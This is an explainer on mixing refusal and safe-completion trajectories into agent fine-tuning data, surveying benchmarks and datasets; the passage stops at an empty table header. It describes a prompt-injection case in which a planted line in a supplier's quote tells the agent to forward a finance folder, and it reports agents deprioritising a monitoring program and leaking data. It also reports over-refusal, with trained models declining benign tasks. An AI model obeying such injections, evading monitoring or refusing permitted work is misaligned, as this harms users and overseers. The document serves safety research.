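# Mixing Safety Trajectories into Agent Fine-Tuning Data

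## What are safety trajectories, and why add them to an agent's training data?

A safety trajectory is a training example in which an AI agent refuses a harmful request, or avoids a hazard and still finishes a legitimate task. Developers mix these examples into an agent's training data because training only on completed tasks tends to make a model more likely to carry out harmful requests.

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, based on everything that came before. An agent is a language model that acts, by calling tools or operating a computer over several steps, whereas a chatbot only produces text. A tool call is structured output that names a program and its inputs, for example an email function with a recipient, a subject and a body. Software around the model runs the program and adds the result to the model's context, where it informs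 the next step. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another call. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) calls this ability "function calling" or "tool use". A trajectory is the full record of one task, including the request, the agent's actions, the results returned and the final answer.

Most models that become agents can already chat and, to some degree, decline harmful questions. Developers then continue training them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses, or trajectories in the case of an agent.

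### An office assistant with email and file tools

An ordinary task trajectory might come from an agent that can search files, read a file and send an email. A user asks it to send the minutes of Tuesday's meeting to Priya. The agent searches for the minutes, gets two file names back, opens the newer file to check the date, calls the email tool with Priya's address and the text, and tells the user that the minutes have been sent.

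Now suppose a user asks the same assistant to write to every new employee, posing as the IT desk, and collect their passwords. The desired trajectory contains no tool call, only a message that declines and perhaps offers to draft a genuine security notice. This is a refusal trajectory. A refusal can also come partway through. If the user had asked the agent to send "the message in draft.txt" to all new staff, the agent would have to open the file before it could detect the fraud, so the trajectory would contain one harmless call followed by a refusal. In both cases the harm is direct, meaning that the user requests it.

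Harm is indirect when the request is benign but the hazard is in a tool's output or the environment. Suppose the user asks an agent to summarize a supplier's quote and email the summary to Priya. The quote contains a line telling any AI assistant to forward the finance folder to an outside address. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tool results as entering the prompt "as factual context", so the planted line reaches the model by the same route as the prices. If the agent obeys the line, it leaks the folder, but if it refuses the whole job, the user gets no summary. In a safe-completion trajectory, the agent ignores the line, emails the summary and tells the user about the odd instruction. Planted instructions like this are called prompt injections, and they are only one source of indirect harm. Another is a clean-up command that would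 delete more files than the user meant.

### The training objective

Fine-tuning on a mixture of these examples minimises one quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(c,\,y)\,\in\,D}\log p_\theta(y \mid c), \qquad D = D_{\text{task}} \cup D_{\text{refusal}} \cup D_{\text{safe-completion}}$$

Here *y* is a token the agent wrote in an example, *c* is the context before it, *N* is the number of such tokens, and *θ* stands for the model's adjustable weights. Requests and tool results usually count only as context. If the model gives the example's next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the sum; at a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. Training shifts the weights to lower the average, which makes the examples more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent loss for chat models, with one set of ordinary instructions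 and one of toxic prompts paired with safe refusals.

The loss formula has no term for safety, so a model learns to refuse from it only if *D* contains harmful requests followed by refusals. Without the refusal and safe-completion sets, every context continues with an action or a report that the job is done, and the model gets no example of refusing. Training may also weaken the model's existing tendency to refuse. Next-token probabilities sum to one, so making an opening tool call more likely takes probability from other openings, including "I can't".

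A habit of acting learned from benign requests may spread to harmful ones, even if the data contains only benign requests. Lu and colleagues describe how training on one prompt changes a model's response to another roughly in proportion to the similarity of the two, as measured by how each depends on the model's weights. They use this to explain why a model trained to refuse toxic prompts also starts refusing harmless prompts that merely look toxic. Training a model to comply with harmless prompts should likewise make it more willing to comply with harmful prompts that resemble them. A request to email stolen data and a request to email meeting minutes come with the same tool list, the same format and much of the same vocabulary, so a model that learns to send the minutes could easily become more willing to send the stolen data.

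The safety share is the fraction of the mixture made up of safety trajectories, and it means little unless the report states whether it is measured in examples or tokens. If a mixture has 90 completed tasks of 1,000 agent-written tokens each and 10 refusals of 50 tokens each, refusals are 10% of the examples but about 0.6% of the tokens, and the loss above averages over tokens.

### What completed tasks alone do to a model

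Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, measured the loss of safety directly. They fine-tuned three open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GLM-4-9B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on benign demonstrations of web navigation and, separately, of solving tasks by writing code. They also fine-tuned two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash, on the code demonstrations. Before and after fine-tuning, they tested each model on harmful tasks. The 63 web tasks took place on imitation websites and included buying illegal goods and posting abuse. The 2,085 code tasks came from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of risky operations such as deleting system files.

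| Model | Domain | Harmful tasks completed, before → after | Harmful tasks refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Web | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4-9B | Web | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Web | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4-9B | Code | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
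| Gemini-2.0-flash | Code | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Completion of harmful tasks rose in all eight comparisons, while refusal fell in six. The two exceptions help separate the effect of greater skill from the effect of lost refusal. Qwen2.5 refused more of the harmful web tasks after fine-tuning but still completed four times as many. That increase must come from greater skill, because the model completed only 3% of ordinary web tasks before fine-tuning, and an agent that can't navigate an online shop can't buy anything illegal there. Lost refusal is clearer in Llama-3.1, which refused 20 of 63 harmful web tasks before fine-tuning and 5 afterward. GLM-4 and Qwen2.5 each refused only two web tasks before fine-tuning, so their refusals had little room to fall. The web agents' instructions may have contributed to these low counts, since they included the line "try your best not to reject user's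 demand."

Before fine-tuning, every refusal by Llama-3.1 on the web tasks began with "I cannot". After fine-tuning, the model put most of the probability for its first few tokens on words that start a task, as one would expect from the training objective. When Hahm and colleagues forced the fine-tuned model to begin each response with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22% to 10%. Their proposed remedy is to begin every response with a sentence, found by automatic search, chosen to make the agent refuse harmful tasks but still carry out benign ones. With this sentence, Llama-3.1 refused 79% of the harmful web tasks.

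Hahm and colleagues compared this remedy with a safety instruction or a few worked examples in the prompt, and with separate guardrail models that screen requests. All of these are applied after training. Their results establish the problem, but they did not test the most obvious remedy, which is adding refusals or other safety examples to the fine-tuning data.

### From chat data to tool use

Two years earlier, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had described a remedy in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They took 20,000 general chat instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 harmful ones, each with a safe response, usually a refusal. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B and 13B and Falcon 7B on these mixtures. Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions in their test. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000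 (about 2% to 5% of the examples in the mixture) reduced it substantially. Scores on standard tests of reading and reasoning barely changed.

Two of their other findings suggest problems for agents. First, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. This tendency to decline legitimate requests, called over-refusal, has persisted since 2023. When Lu and colleagues repeated the recipe on newer Qwen and Llama models, with 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones, the two larger models resisted more than 90% of toxic prompts but also rejected more than 20% of prompts that only looked toxic. Second, Bianchi and colleagues found that the form of the training request mattered. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied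 more often with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide...") than models trained on instructions. If refusal carries over imperfectly from questions to commands, we can't assume it will carry over from chat messages to tool calls.

*Towards Tool Use Alignment of Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to tool use. Its dataset, ToolAlign, combines 40,000 ordinary tool-use examples with 2,841 examples of harmlessness and 3,881 of "autonomy", in which the model answers directly because it needs no tool. The harmlessness examples are the safety data, and they make up about 6% of all examples. About 2,000 of them concern direct harm. The other 841 concern indirect harm, in which the request is normal but a tool returns something harmful, such as a phishing link or malicious script, and the example response declines to use it.

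The starting model, ToolLLaMA, had learned tool use from a large collection of benign examples and refused none of the harmful instructions in the test. After SFT on the mixture, it refused 96.4% of them and all the harmful tool results, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 32.7% to 27.3%. Chen and colleagues suspect a trade-off between helpfulness and the new behaviours. The result doesn't show that learning to refuse caused the drop, because the same mixture also taught the model not to use tools when it could answer without them. A further round of training on pairs of better and worse responses (direct preference optimisation) raised ordinary success to 49.8% without weakening refusal.

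These refusal figures come from ToolAlign's own test cases, so they show that the model learned what it was taught, but are much weaker evidence that it would apply this elsewhere. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentAlign* that ToolAlign's instructions are mostly requests for information and leave out operations that change something, such as sending an email or downloading software. In the office example, ToolAlign would cover looking up a colleague's private details better than mailing the fake notice from the IT desk.

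### What the tests measure

A test of direct harm needs tasks that an agent can actually carry out and a way to tell refusal from incompetence. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 handwritten, explicitly malicious tasks in 11 categories, from copyright to terrorism. Variations in wording and level of detail bring the total to 440. The tools are imitations without side effects. Grading relies mainly on fixed checks. In a task about ordering a forged passport, for example, these check whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address, and a language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport. The harm score is the average over tasks, including partial credit for partial success, and lower is safer. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the agent declines. Some refusals come after several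 tool calls, so the language model judge reads all of the agent's messages to identify them. Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate.

The benign twins help show whether a model has a low harm score because it refuses harmful tasks or because it is bad at using tools. Zhang and colleagues tested two models on a version of AgentHarm with 176 harmful and 176 benign tasks. Before any safety training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a harm score of 41.9% and Ministral-8B-Instruct had one of 67.4%. Qwen refused 21.6% of the harmful tasks, while Ministral refused none. But Qwen scored only 52.4% on the harmful tasks it attempted, and it also scored lower than Ministral on the benign tasks, 53.4% to 69.1%. More than half of the gap in harm scores comes from Qwen's weaker tool use.

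AgentHarm acknowledges several limits. Its prompts are in English, the user sends only one request, and the tasks are fairly easy. It also excludes indirect harm by design.

*Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) fills part of that gap with 2,000 test cases in 349 simulated environments. There are 250 cases for each of eight kinds of risk, including data leaks, loss of property and physical harm. The paper also lists ten ways in which agents fail. Some involve no malice, as when an agent emails "John" without asking which John the user means, turns off all the fire alarms on request, or repeats a false infection rate that it could have checked with another tool. The team fine-tuned a language model to read each whole interaction and label it safe or unsafe. None of the 16 agents they tested scored above 60%. The score differs from a refusal rate because the safe course is sometimes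 to ask a question or make an extra tool call, and a model that has learned only to refuse has not learned to do either.

Other benchmarks measure task success, and researchers use them to see how much safety training reduces it. BFCL tests whether a model produces valid function calls. *API-Bank* (2023) tests planning, finding the right tool and calling it. *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that API-Bank has 53 tools and 264 annotated dialogues, and that it scores the accuracy of the calls and how closely the model's replies match reference answers. *OSWorld* (2024) tests computer-operating agents on 369 tasks in real applications, mostly on Ubuntu Linux, and a script for each task checks the outcome.

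An unchanged score on these tests is weak evidence that an agent has not become overcautious, because the tests consist of ordinary requests. An agent could keep its full BFCL score while refusing anything that resembles an attack, including a security engineer's legitimate request. The benign half of AgentHarm is more likely to reveal this problem because its topics are so close to the harmful ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that the field lacks a unified benchmark whose measures would include how many tasks an agent completes both safely and correctly, which is what safe-completion trajectories are meant to teach.

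## How are harmful tasks and safe responses produced for training?

Developers usually have one language model write harmful requests for a set of simulated tools and another model write the safe responses. The requests are harder to write, because a harmful request is most useful for training if the agent could carry it out with its tools.

Zhang and colleagues, who built AgentAlign, report that a language model asked directly for harmful tasks often writes ones that fit no particular tool or lack information needed to run the tool. Suppose a training example shows the office assistant refusing to empty a stranger's bank account. The assistant has no banking tool, so it would also have to turn down a user who wanted to pay the rent. From such examples, a model may learn to decline tasks it has no tool for, and learn little about harm. Missing details cause a similar problem. If a user wants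 a fake security notice sent to all new staff, but neither the request nor any file contains their addresses, even a fully compliant agent couldn't send it.

People can write better requests, but they work slowly. AgentHarm's 110 handwritten tasks are enough for a test, but a training set needs thousands. Zhou, Wang and colleagues estimate in *SafeAgent* (2025) that a skilled annotator needs about 0.3 hours per example and earns $20 to $25 an hour in the United States. At that rate, 5,000 examples would cost $30,000 to $37,500.

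Three projects from 2025 automated the production of harmful tasks and safe responses, each from a different starting point. AgentAlign starts from common patterns of misuse, ToolSafety from individual tools, and AutoSafe from the damage an agent might cause. Some developers instead add hazards to ordinary computer-use tasks.

### AgentAlign: requests built from patterns of misuse

Zhang and colleagues first planned to use real tools from RapidAPI Hub, an online marketplace for programming interfaces. Even after extensive cleaning, many interfaces lacked descriptions or did not work, and most only retrieved data. The team therefore wrote 86 simulated tools, each a short program with a precise description of its inputs. The image generator, for example, checks the inputs, waits for a plausible time and returns four made-up image addresses. Tools that would normally change something in the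 real world, such as the email tool, only return a simulated result.

The 86 tools are concrete versions of 42 abstract capabilities, such as "web search", "manage files" and "send email". Zhang and colleagues also defined 8 categories of harm (cybercrime, online fraud, self-harm, bias, misinformation, illicit trade, privacy and intellectual property) and 64 subcategories, such as phishing and deepfake creation.

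They connected the two lists with behaviour chains, which are sequences of one to five capabilities that could serve a harmful purpose. The team wrote a few chains by hand, then gave a language model the capabilities and one harm category at a time and asked for two or three chains per subcategory. They removed illogical and impractical chains by hand, which left 240. One chain for plagiarism consists of a web search, a file operation and a social media post. Someone could use it to find valuable articles, alter them and republish them without credit.

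A chain becomes executable when each capability is replaced by a concrete tool. If each of its *N* steps has *M* suitable tools, the chain has

$$\underbrace{M \times M \times \cdots \times M}_{N\ \text{steps}} = M^N$$

versions. The plagiarism chain has three steps, so two tools per step would give 2³ = 8 versions and four tools per step would give 4³ = 64. When the number of tools differs between steps, the numbers multiply in the same way. With four search engines, two file tools and three posting tools, the chain would have 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 versions. AgentAlign has about two tools per capability on average, so a typical five-step chain has around 2⁵ = 32. Zhang and colleagues sampled from these combinations and did not use them all.

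Swapping tools changes the tool names and inputs, but not the underlying plan. The finished dataset contains 4,956 harmful requests, about 21 for each of the 240 chains, so it has far fewer distinct plans than examples.

For each sampled combination, a language model received the harm subcategory, an explanation of the chain and descriptions of the tools, with instructions to act as a security tester and write five natural-sounding requests that used every tool and supplied every necessary input. For benign requests, the prompt left out the harmful purpose and described a product manager looking for useful applications of the same chain. For example, the model might use the plagiarism chain to write a benign request to find recent articles on nutrition, save some notes and post a summary with links.

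Harmful and benign requests come from the same tool chains, so the tools and their order aren't enough to tell them apart well. A model also has to consider the request's purpose and details. Zhang and colleagues made the distinction harder by adding borderline benign requests, which involve sensitive operations in legitimate settings such as security testing and medical research.

### Two checks and two response models

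Generated requests can be mislabeled. A language model may soften a harmful request until it is innocent, or it may write a harmful request when asked for a benign one because the chain it was given was devised for crime. In the first validation stage, another language model call looks for an innocent reading of each request labeled harmful and a harmful reading of each one labeled benign. It applies a stricter standard of harm to the requests labeled benign, to keep disguised misuse out of the examples the agent will learn to carry out.

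The second stage tests whether a request can be executed. Mistral Large attempts each one with the supplied tools. It almost never refused such requests, so if it gets stuck, the likely cause is a missing input or some other practical obstacle. Refusals from a model with stronger safety training would have hidden such faults.

Mistral Large also produced the trajectories for benign requests by calling the simulated tools and reading their results until it finished the task. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the refusals for harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues discarded benign requests when the model refused and harmful requests when it complied.

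Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 86.4% of harmful tasks in the team's AgentHarm test, but it also refused 15.9% of the benign ones. By using it only for harmful requests, the team avoided copying its refusals of legitimate work. However, the filter probably removes some of the most instructive cases. If Haiku fails to detect a subtle fraud and carries it out, the filter drops the request from the dataset, and the new model gets no example of refusing it.

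The finished dataset has 18,749 examples:

| Part of AgentAlign | Examples | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with refusals | 4,956 | 26% |
| Benign requests from the team's own pipeline | 9,783 | 52% |
| Tool-use examples from public datasets | 4,010 | 21% |

The public examples come from ToolACE (1,840) and Glaive (2,170), two general collections of tool-use data. *SafeHarbor* (2026), which uses AgentAlign to build a guardrail, reports the same split of 4,956 harmful and 13,793 benign examples. Zhang and colleagues chose the ratio after pilot experiments. The models they trained on the mixture refused 80% to 89% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks.

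AgentAlign covers only direct harm. Zhang and colleagues describe the agent's decision to execute or refuse as a function of the request and the available tools, but not of tool results. In the office example, the dataset could provide a refusal to send the fake security notice, but not an example of handling the supplier's quote with its hidden instruction. The simulated users also don't add information or change their request partway through, as real users often do.

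### ToolSafety: requests built around individual tools

Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also covered indirect harm in *ToolSafety*. They gathered 10,088 tools from three public datasets and kept 2,441 whose input could contain or trigger harmful content, or whose output could contain it. They kept a search function because someone could use it to look for illegal material, but removed a currency converter.

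Judging tools one at a time brings in many different tools, but it can miss harm that comes from combining them. A currency converter is harmless alone, yet it could be one step in laundering stolen money. AgentAlign's chains can represent such a plan, whereas ToolSafety's selection removes the converter before anyone writes a request.

For each remaining tool, GPT-4o simulated the user, the assistant and the environment that returns tool results. To create an example of direct harm, the simulated user received the tool's description and three harmful topics drawn at random from 16 categories. It chose the topic that suited the tool best and wrote a request, and the simulated assistant wrote a safe refusal. In one example, the user wants to publish a post that hints at suicide. The assistant declines and suggests contacting a mental health professional or a support hotline.

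For indirect harm, the simulated user wrote an ordinary request, and the simulated environment returned a harmful result. In one example, the user asks for an inspiring quotation by its number, the tool returns text that recommends dangerous combinations of drugs, and the assistant declines to pass it on.

Xie and colleagues turned these single-step examples into multi-step ones by adding harmless steps at the front. They gave GPT-4o the original request, the tool's description and a few sample conversations. GPT-4o then wrote a longer request and a series of tool calls, the last of which had to use the original tool. They inserted the original harmful result after that last call and kept the original refusal as the ending. For example, a request for one quotation can become a request for an article about creativity, a practical tip and then a quotation, so that the agent sees the harmful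 text only at the third step.

The final dataset has 14,290 examples, of which 5,668 show direct harm, 4,311 show single-step indirect harm and 4,311 show multi-step indirect harm. The last two numbers match because the multi-step examples extend the single-step ones. The multi-step examples train the model to refuse after several successful tool calls, but they add no new harmful tool results. The harm always arrives in the last result, so none shows an agent encountering a hazard early, setting it aside and continuing with the task.

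A published example about creativity shows the drawback. The agent collects a harmless article and a harmless tip, then comes across an insulting quotation. It apologises for the quotation and offers to fetch another, but doesn't pass on the article or the tip, although the user asked for both.

Most of the indirect examples also concern offensive, illegal or misleading content rather than dangerous actions. Only 134 of the 4,311 single-step cases fall into the prompt injection category. The dataset therefore has many more examples of agents withholding objectionable content than of agents ignoring hidden instructions, such as one to forward a folder.

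### What was wrong with ToolAlign's examples

ToolSafety's procedure responds in part to weaknesses in the earlier ToolAlign dataset. ToolAlign adapted its instructions from existing tool-use and chat safety datasets and took most of its tools from RapidAPI Hub, which helps explain why most of its requests only seek information. According to Xie and colleagues, ToolAlign started with harmful instructions and then looked for matching tools, which limited the range of tools and could produce poor matches. ToolAlign also inserted harmful text into tool results without ensuring that the text suited the tool. If a weather service returns hate speech, for example, a model might learn to react to the obvious mismatch.

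Xie and colleagues found a more obvious pattern in the wording of ToolAlign, where 1,354 of 2,000 harmful inputs joined two requests with "Additionally". A model trained on these inputs could lower its loss by associating the word with harm. Test cases with the same construction would not reveal the mistake.

Xie and colleagues compared the coverage of ToolSafety and ToolAlign by converting the examples in each dataset into numerical representations of their meaning and plotting them in two dimensions. ToolAlign's points all fell within the area that ToolSafety covered. This fits with ToolSafety's larger range of tools, but such plots distort distances, so they can't show that ToolSafety covers every kind of situation in ToolAlign.

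### AutoSafe: simulated accidents and corrected actions

An agent given a vague but legitimate request such as "clean up the system" could delete everything on the computer, but refusing is also a poor response. In AutoSafe, Zhou and colleagues created training examples for such situations by letting an agent proceed until it was about to make a mistake, then searching for a better action.

The process starts with a combination of tools and one of ten kinds of damage, such as a privacy breach or financial loss. A combination might pair a terminal, which can read files, with a tool for posting on Twitter. GPT-4o writes a normal, vague or malicious user instruction for these tools. An agent begins the task while another instance of GPT-4o simulates the tools. An evaluator, also GPT-4o, examines each proposed action.

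Suppose the instruction is to read "tweets.txt" and post its contents. Reading the file is safe, and posting is dangerous only if the file contains something private or offensive. The simulator can supply such content. Once the evaluator labels the agent's next action unsafe, the system saves the instruction and everything that happened before that action. Zhou and colleagues call this record a risk scenario.

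The system then returns the agent to that point. If its next action is unsafe, another model explains what is wrong, and the agent tries again after seeing the criticism. This repeats until the evaluator accepts an action or the system reaches its attempt limit. Zhou and colleagues call the process self-reflection, although the criticism comes from a separate model call.

Fine-tuning uses the risk scenario as context and the accepted action as the response to imitate, leaving out the criticism. The model therefore learns to choose the safer action immediately, without the time and expense of reflecting on each step. Each example teaches only the next action, whereas AgentAlign's benign examples show how to complete a whole task.

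Zhou and colleagues generated 500 user instructions for training and fine-tuned four open-weight models. They tested the models on 50 scenarios based on ToolEmu (an earlier benchmark with simulated tools), 50 new scenarios from AutoSafe, and 32 risky cases that annotators had found by using a real computer terminal. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent acted safely.

| Model | ToolEmu-based, before → after | AutoSafe's own, before → after | Terminal, before → after |
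|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% → 58% | 12% → 62% | 31% → 63% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20% → 64% | 16% → 64% | 38% → 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% → 74% | 20% → 68% | 28% → 59% |
| GLM-4-9B | 36% → 78% | 27% → 76% | 47% → 72% |

The average gain was about 45 percentage points on the two simulated sets and about 29 on the terminal cases. None of the four closed models compared, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, exceeded 38% on any of the three sets without extra safety measures. The conference version, *SafeAgent* (2026), gives the same average gains and uses that name for the method too.

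Reflection during use was less reliable than training on its results. On the ToolEmu-based scenarios, reflection during use raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 20% to 44% but lowered Qwen2.5's from 32% to 26%.

The simulated results depend heavily on GPT-4o's safety judgments. A GPT-4o evaluator selected the actions safe enough for the training data, and Zhou and colleagues also validated their evaluator as a measure of test performance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51 between the evaluator and human annotators, compared with 0.63 between the humans themselves. A model could therefore gain points partly by learning what the evaluator scores highly. The terminal cases are a better test of practical value because they came from real systems instead of the simulator, but there are only 32.

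Zhou and colleagues also checked that the agents had not become safe by doing nothing. Human judges found that Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled 92% of test instructions in the ToolEmu-based scenarios, up from 40%, and the other models also improved. These instructions came from the risk scenarios, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the agents do routine work.

### How good are the generated examples?

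AutoSafe automatically generates an instruction and the trajectory that leads to an unsafe action in about a minute, for about $0.10. These figures exclude the search for a corrected action, but even several times that cost would be well below the $6 or more that Zhou and colleagues' figures imply for manual annotation. Low cost is an advantage only if the examples are usable, and the checks on AgentAlign and ToolSafety differ in what they can establish.

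Zhang and colleagues had three annotators check 100 AgentAlign instructions, half harmful and half benign, for mismatched labels and obvious logical flaws. At least two annotators accepted 93% of the instructions, and all three accepted 88%. Because the sample is small, the true majority acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. If it is 93%, roughly 1,000 of the 14,739 examples from the team's own pipeline have a faulty instruction. The annotators did not grade the responses, so these rates don't measure how often Mistral Large completed a benign task correctly or how well Claude 3.5 Haiku explained a refusal.

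ToolSafety began with 8,665 direct-harm and 5,403 single-step indirect-harm examples. GPT-4o checked whether each contained a harmful request or tool result, ended with a safe response and had no formatting errors. The check removed about 35% of the direct examples and 20% of the indirect ones. Xie and colleagues report discarding 4,069 examples in total, but their counts before and after the check differ by 4,089.

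They then examined 200 accepted examples by hand and found all of them valid. Finding no errors in 200 examples is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%. They also examined 200 rejected examples and found that most had real faults. Either the request or result was not actually dangerous, or the simulated user had stated a malicious intention without asking for anything. Xie and colleagues created the multi-step examples after this filtering and do not report checking them separately by hand.

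Examples in the published prompts may have led GPT-4o to label ordinary requests as harmful, a problem that a validity check could miss. In the prompt for writing refusals, a user asks for contact information for "John Smith", and the correct response is a refusal because the user has not shown a legitimate reason. The prompt for identifying harmful requests includes a request to convert a dog picture to a different file format. The sample answer marks this request as malicious, yet places it in the category for no harmful content. A model trained on the resulting data could become overcautious.

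Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, examined the released version of ToolSafety because they needed examples they could run for SafeAudit, their method for finding unsafe situations that existing benchmarks overlook. Of 15,569 released items, 6,234 contained at least one tool call and valid descriptions of the tools in use.

Direct-harm examples among the other 60% should fail this filter without being defective, because an agent that refuses a harmful request immediately makes no tool call. But the paper by Xie and colleagues lists 8,622 indirect examples, all of which should contain a call. If the release includes all of them, at least 2,388, or 28%, lack a recorded call or a valid tool description. An exact comparison is impossible because the release has 1,279 more items than the paper describes. Anyone training on the dataset would need to check whether the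 tool descriptions match the calls.

Chen, Yan and colleagues also tested how many of the possible risks ToolSafety covers. They took 50 of its examples from each of four areas, such as online shopping and web search, and had a language model turn them into safety rules. They added the rules to an agent's instructions and generated 500 new situations per area. The agent still behaved unsafely in 42% to 78% of the new situations with GPT-4o-mini, 6% to 30% with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 10% to 35% with Llama-3.1-8B. These results come from written rules and a small part of the dataset, so they don't show how a model trained on all 14,290 examples would behave. They do suggest that a dataset can include a large number of tools and still miss many kinds of mistake, such as acting on outdated information or choosing the wrong person from two with similar names.

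### Can developers make unsafe trajectories safe by deleting the harmful steps?

Every check described so far looks for visible faults in an example. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) tested whether a trajectory could still have a bad influence after its visible faults were gone, an effect Dixit calls phantom transfer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash generated about 1,000 trajectories in which an agent took harmful actions while completing an ordinary task. In one, an agent analysing student work found a printer-monitoring program running on the same computer and lowered its priority. Other agents shut down competing programs or used resources without permission. Gemini then removed the harmful steps and related messages to create a filtered version. For comparison, Dixit had Gemini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generate trajectories that were benign from the start, and took another set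 from ToolACE.

Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each set, then ran each resulting model 1,000 times through a fictional workplace scenario in which an agent can leak confidential information.

| Training data | Runs in which the model leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% |
| Benign from the start, written by Claude | 11.0% |
| Benign from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
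| Harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful steps included | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. Dixit attributes this to the instruction to behave badly, which he says influenced the whole trajectory, including steps that look harmless. An inspection of the tool names found nothing suspicious. The study did not establish whether the influence was in the word choice, the order of the calls or something else.

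The filtering prompt leaves room for another explanation, because the filtered trajectories may have differed from the benign ones in ways that have little to do with hidden intent. Following the prompt, Gemini removed permission checks and checks of available resources along with the harmful commands, so it deleted some careful behaviour too. The filtered trajectories also kept the original system message, including descriptions of tools that the agent no longer used. A filter that removed only harmful commands would help separate the two explanations.

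The finding also comes from only one model and one version of the leaking scenario, so Dixit's 1,000 runs measure the model's randomness in that scenario but not its behaviour across many situations. Blackmail rates stayed below 3% for every model in a similar scenario, and tests of scheming found none. The trajectories contained no written reasoning, unlike those of many deployed agents.

Dixit's negative result applies most directly to a developer who takes recordings of an agent's unsafe behaviour, cuts out the bad steps and uses the rest as examples of good work. AgentAlign and ToolSafety do not rely on this technique. AgentAlign's benign trajectories start from benign requests, and its harmful requests lead to refusals. In ToolSafety, the assistant's part is safe from the beginning. AutoSafe comes closer, because its scenarios contain the steps that led an agent toward an unsafe action,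 but the training loss applies only to the corrected action that follows. Dixit's results favour generating a new trajectory from a benign instruction and testing more than one model as the generator, since Claude's benign trajectories led to less leaking than Gemini's.

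## Does the added safety data work, and does it cost success on ordinary tasks?

Adding refusals to the training data makes small open-weight agents decline most openly harmful requests. Its effect on ordinary tasks is less clear. Two teams trained models on the same dataset, and one found little or no loss in task success, while the other found that its model could no longer complete most multi-turn tasks.

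### AgentAlign's results on AgentHarm

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the AgentAlign mixture and compared them with the originals on AgentHarm's 176 harmful and 176 benign tasks. Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are general-purpose models, while Functionary-Small-v3.2 is Llama-3.1-8B with extra training in tool use. They fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. In the table, the benign score is the average credit per benign task, including partial credit.

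| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harm score | Benign score | Benign tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0% → 79.5% | 67.4% → 10.5% | 69.1% → 63.3% | 0% → 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 41.9% → 6.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% | 0% → 5.7% |
| Functionary | 52.8% → 88.6% | 21.7% → 5.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% | 0.6% → 12.5% |

A prompt telling the original models to refuse harmful requests did much less. It raised Qwen's refusal rate to 44.3% and Functionary's to 61.4%, but Ministral's only to 0.6%. After training, the same prompt raised Ministral's refusal rate from 79.5% to 88.6%. An instruction to refuse seems to help only a model that already has some tendency to refuse tool-based requests, which Ministral lacked until it trained on the examples.

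Part of the fall in harm scores may again reflect weak tool use. On the harmful tasks that Ministral still attempted, its average score dropped from 67.4% to 50.8%. Those tasks may have been harder than the ones it refused, but Xie and colleagues found a similar weakness when they read the outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on ToolSafety. The model refused 76.1% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks, and in 62% of the rest it failed to pass the right details from the request to the right tool.

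The benign scores also depend on both how often a model refuses and how well it does the tasks it attempts. Ministral lost 5.8 points, about 2 from refusals and the rest from lower scores on attempted tasks. Functionary's score on attempted tasks rose from 46.2% to 60.9%, but it refused 22 of the 176 benign tasks, which cancelled about half of the gain.

The gains for Qwen and Functionary may have little to do with safety training. Zhang and colleagues also tested a ReAct prompt, which asks a model to reason before each action. With this prompt, the original Qwen scored 69.3% on benign tasks, better than the trained Qwen without it. If both versions receive the prompt, the trained one does slightly worse for all three models:

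| Model, with the ReAct prompt | Benign score, before → after training | Benign tasks refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
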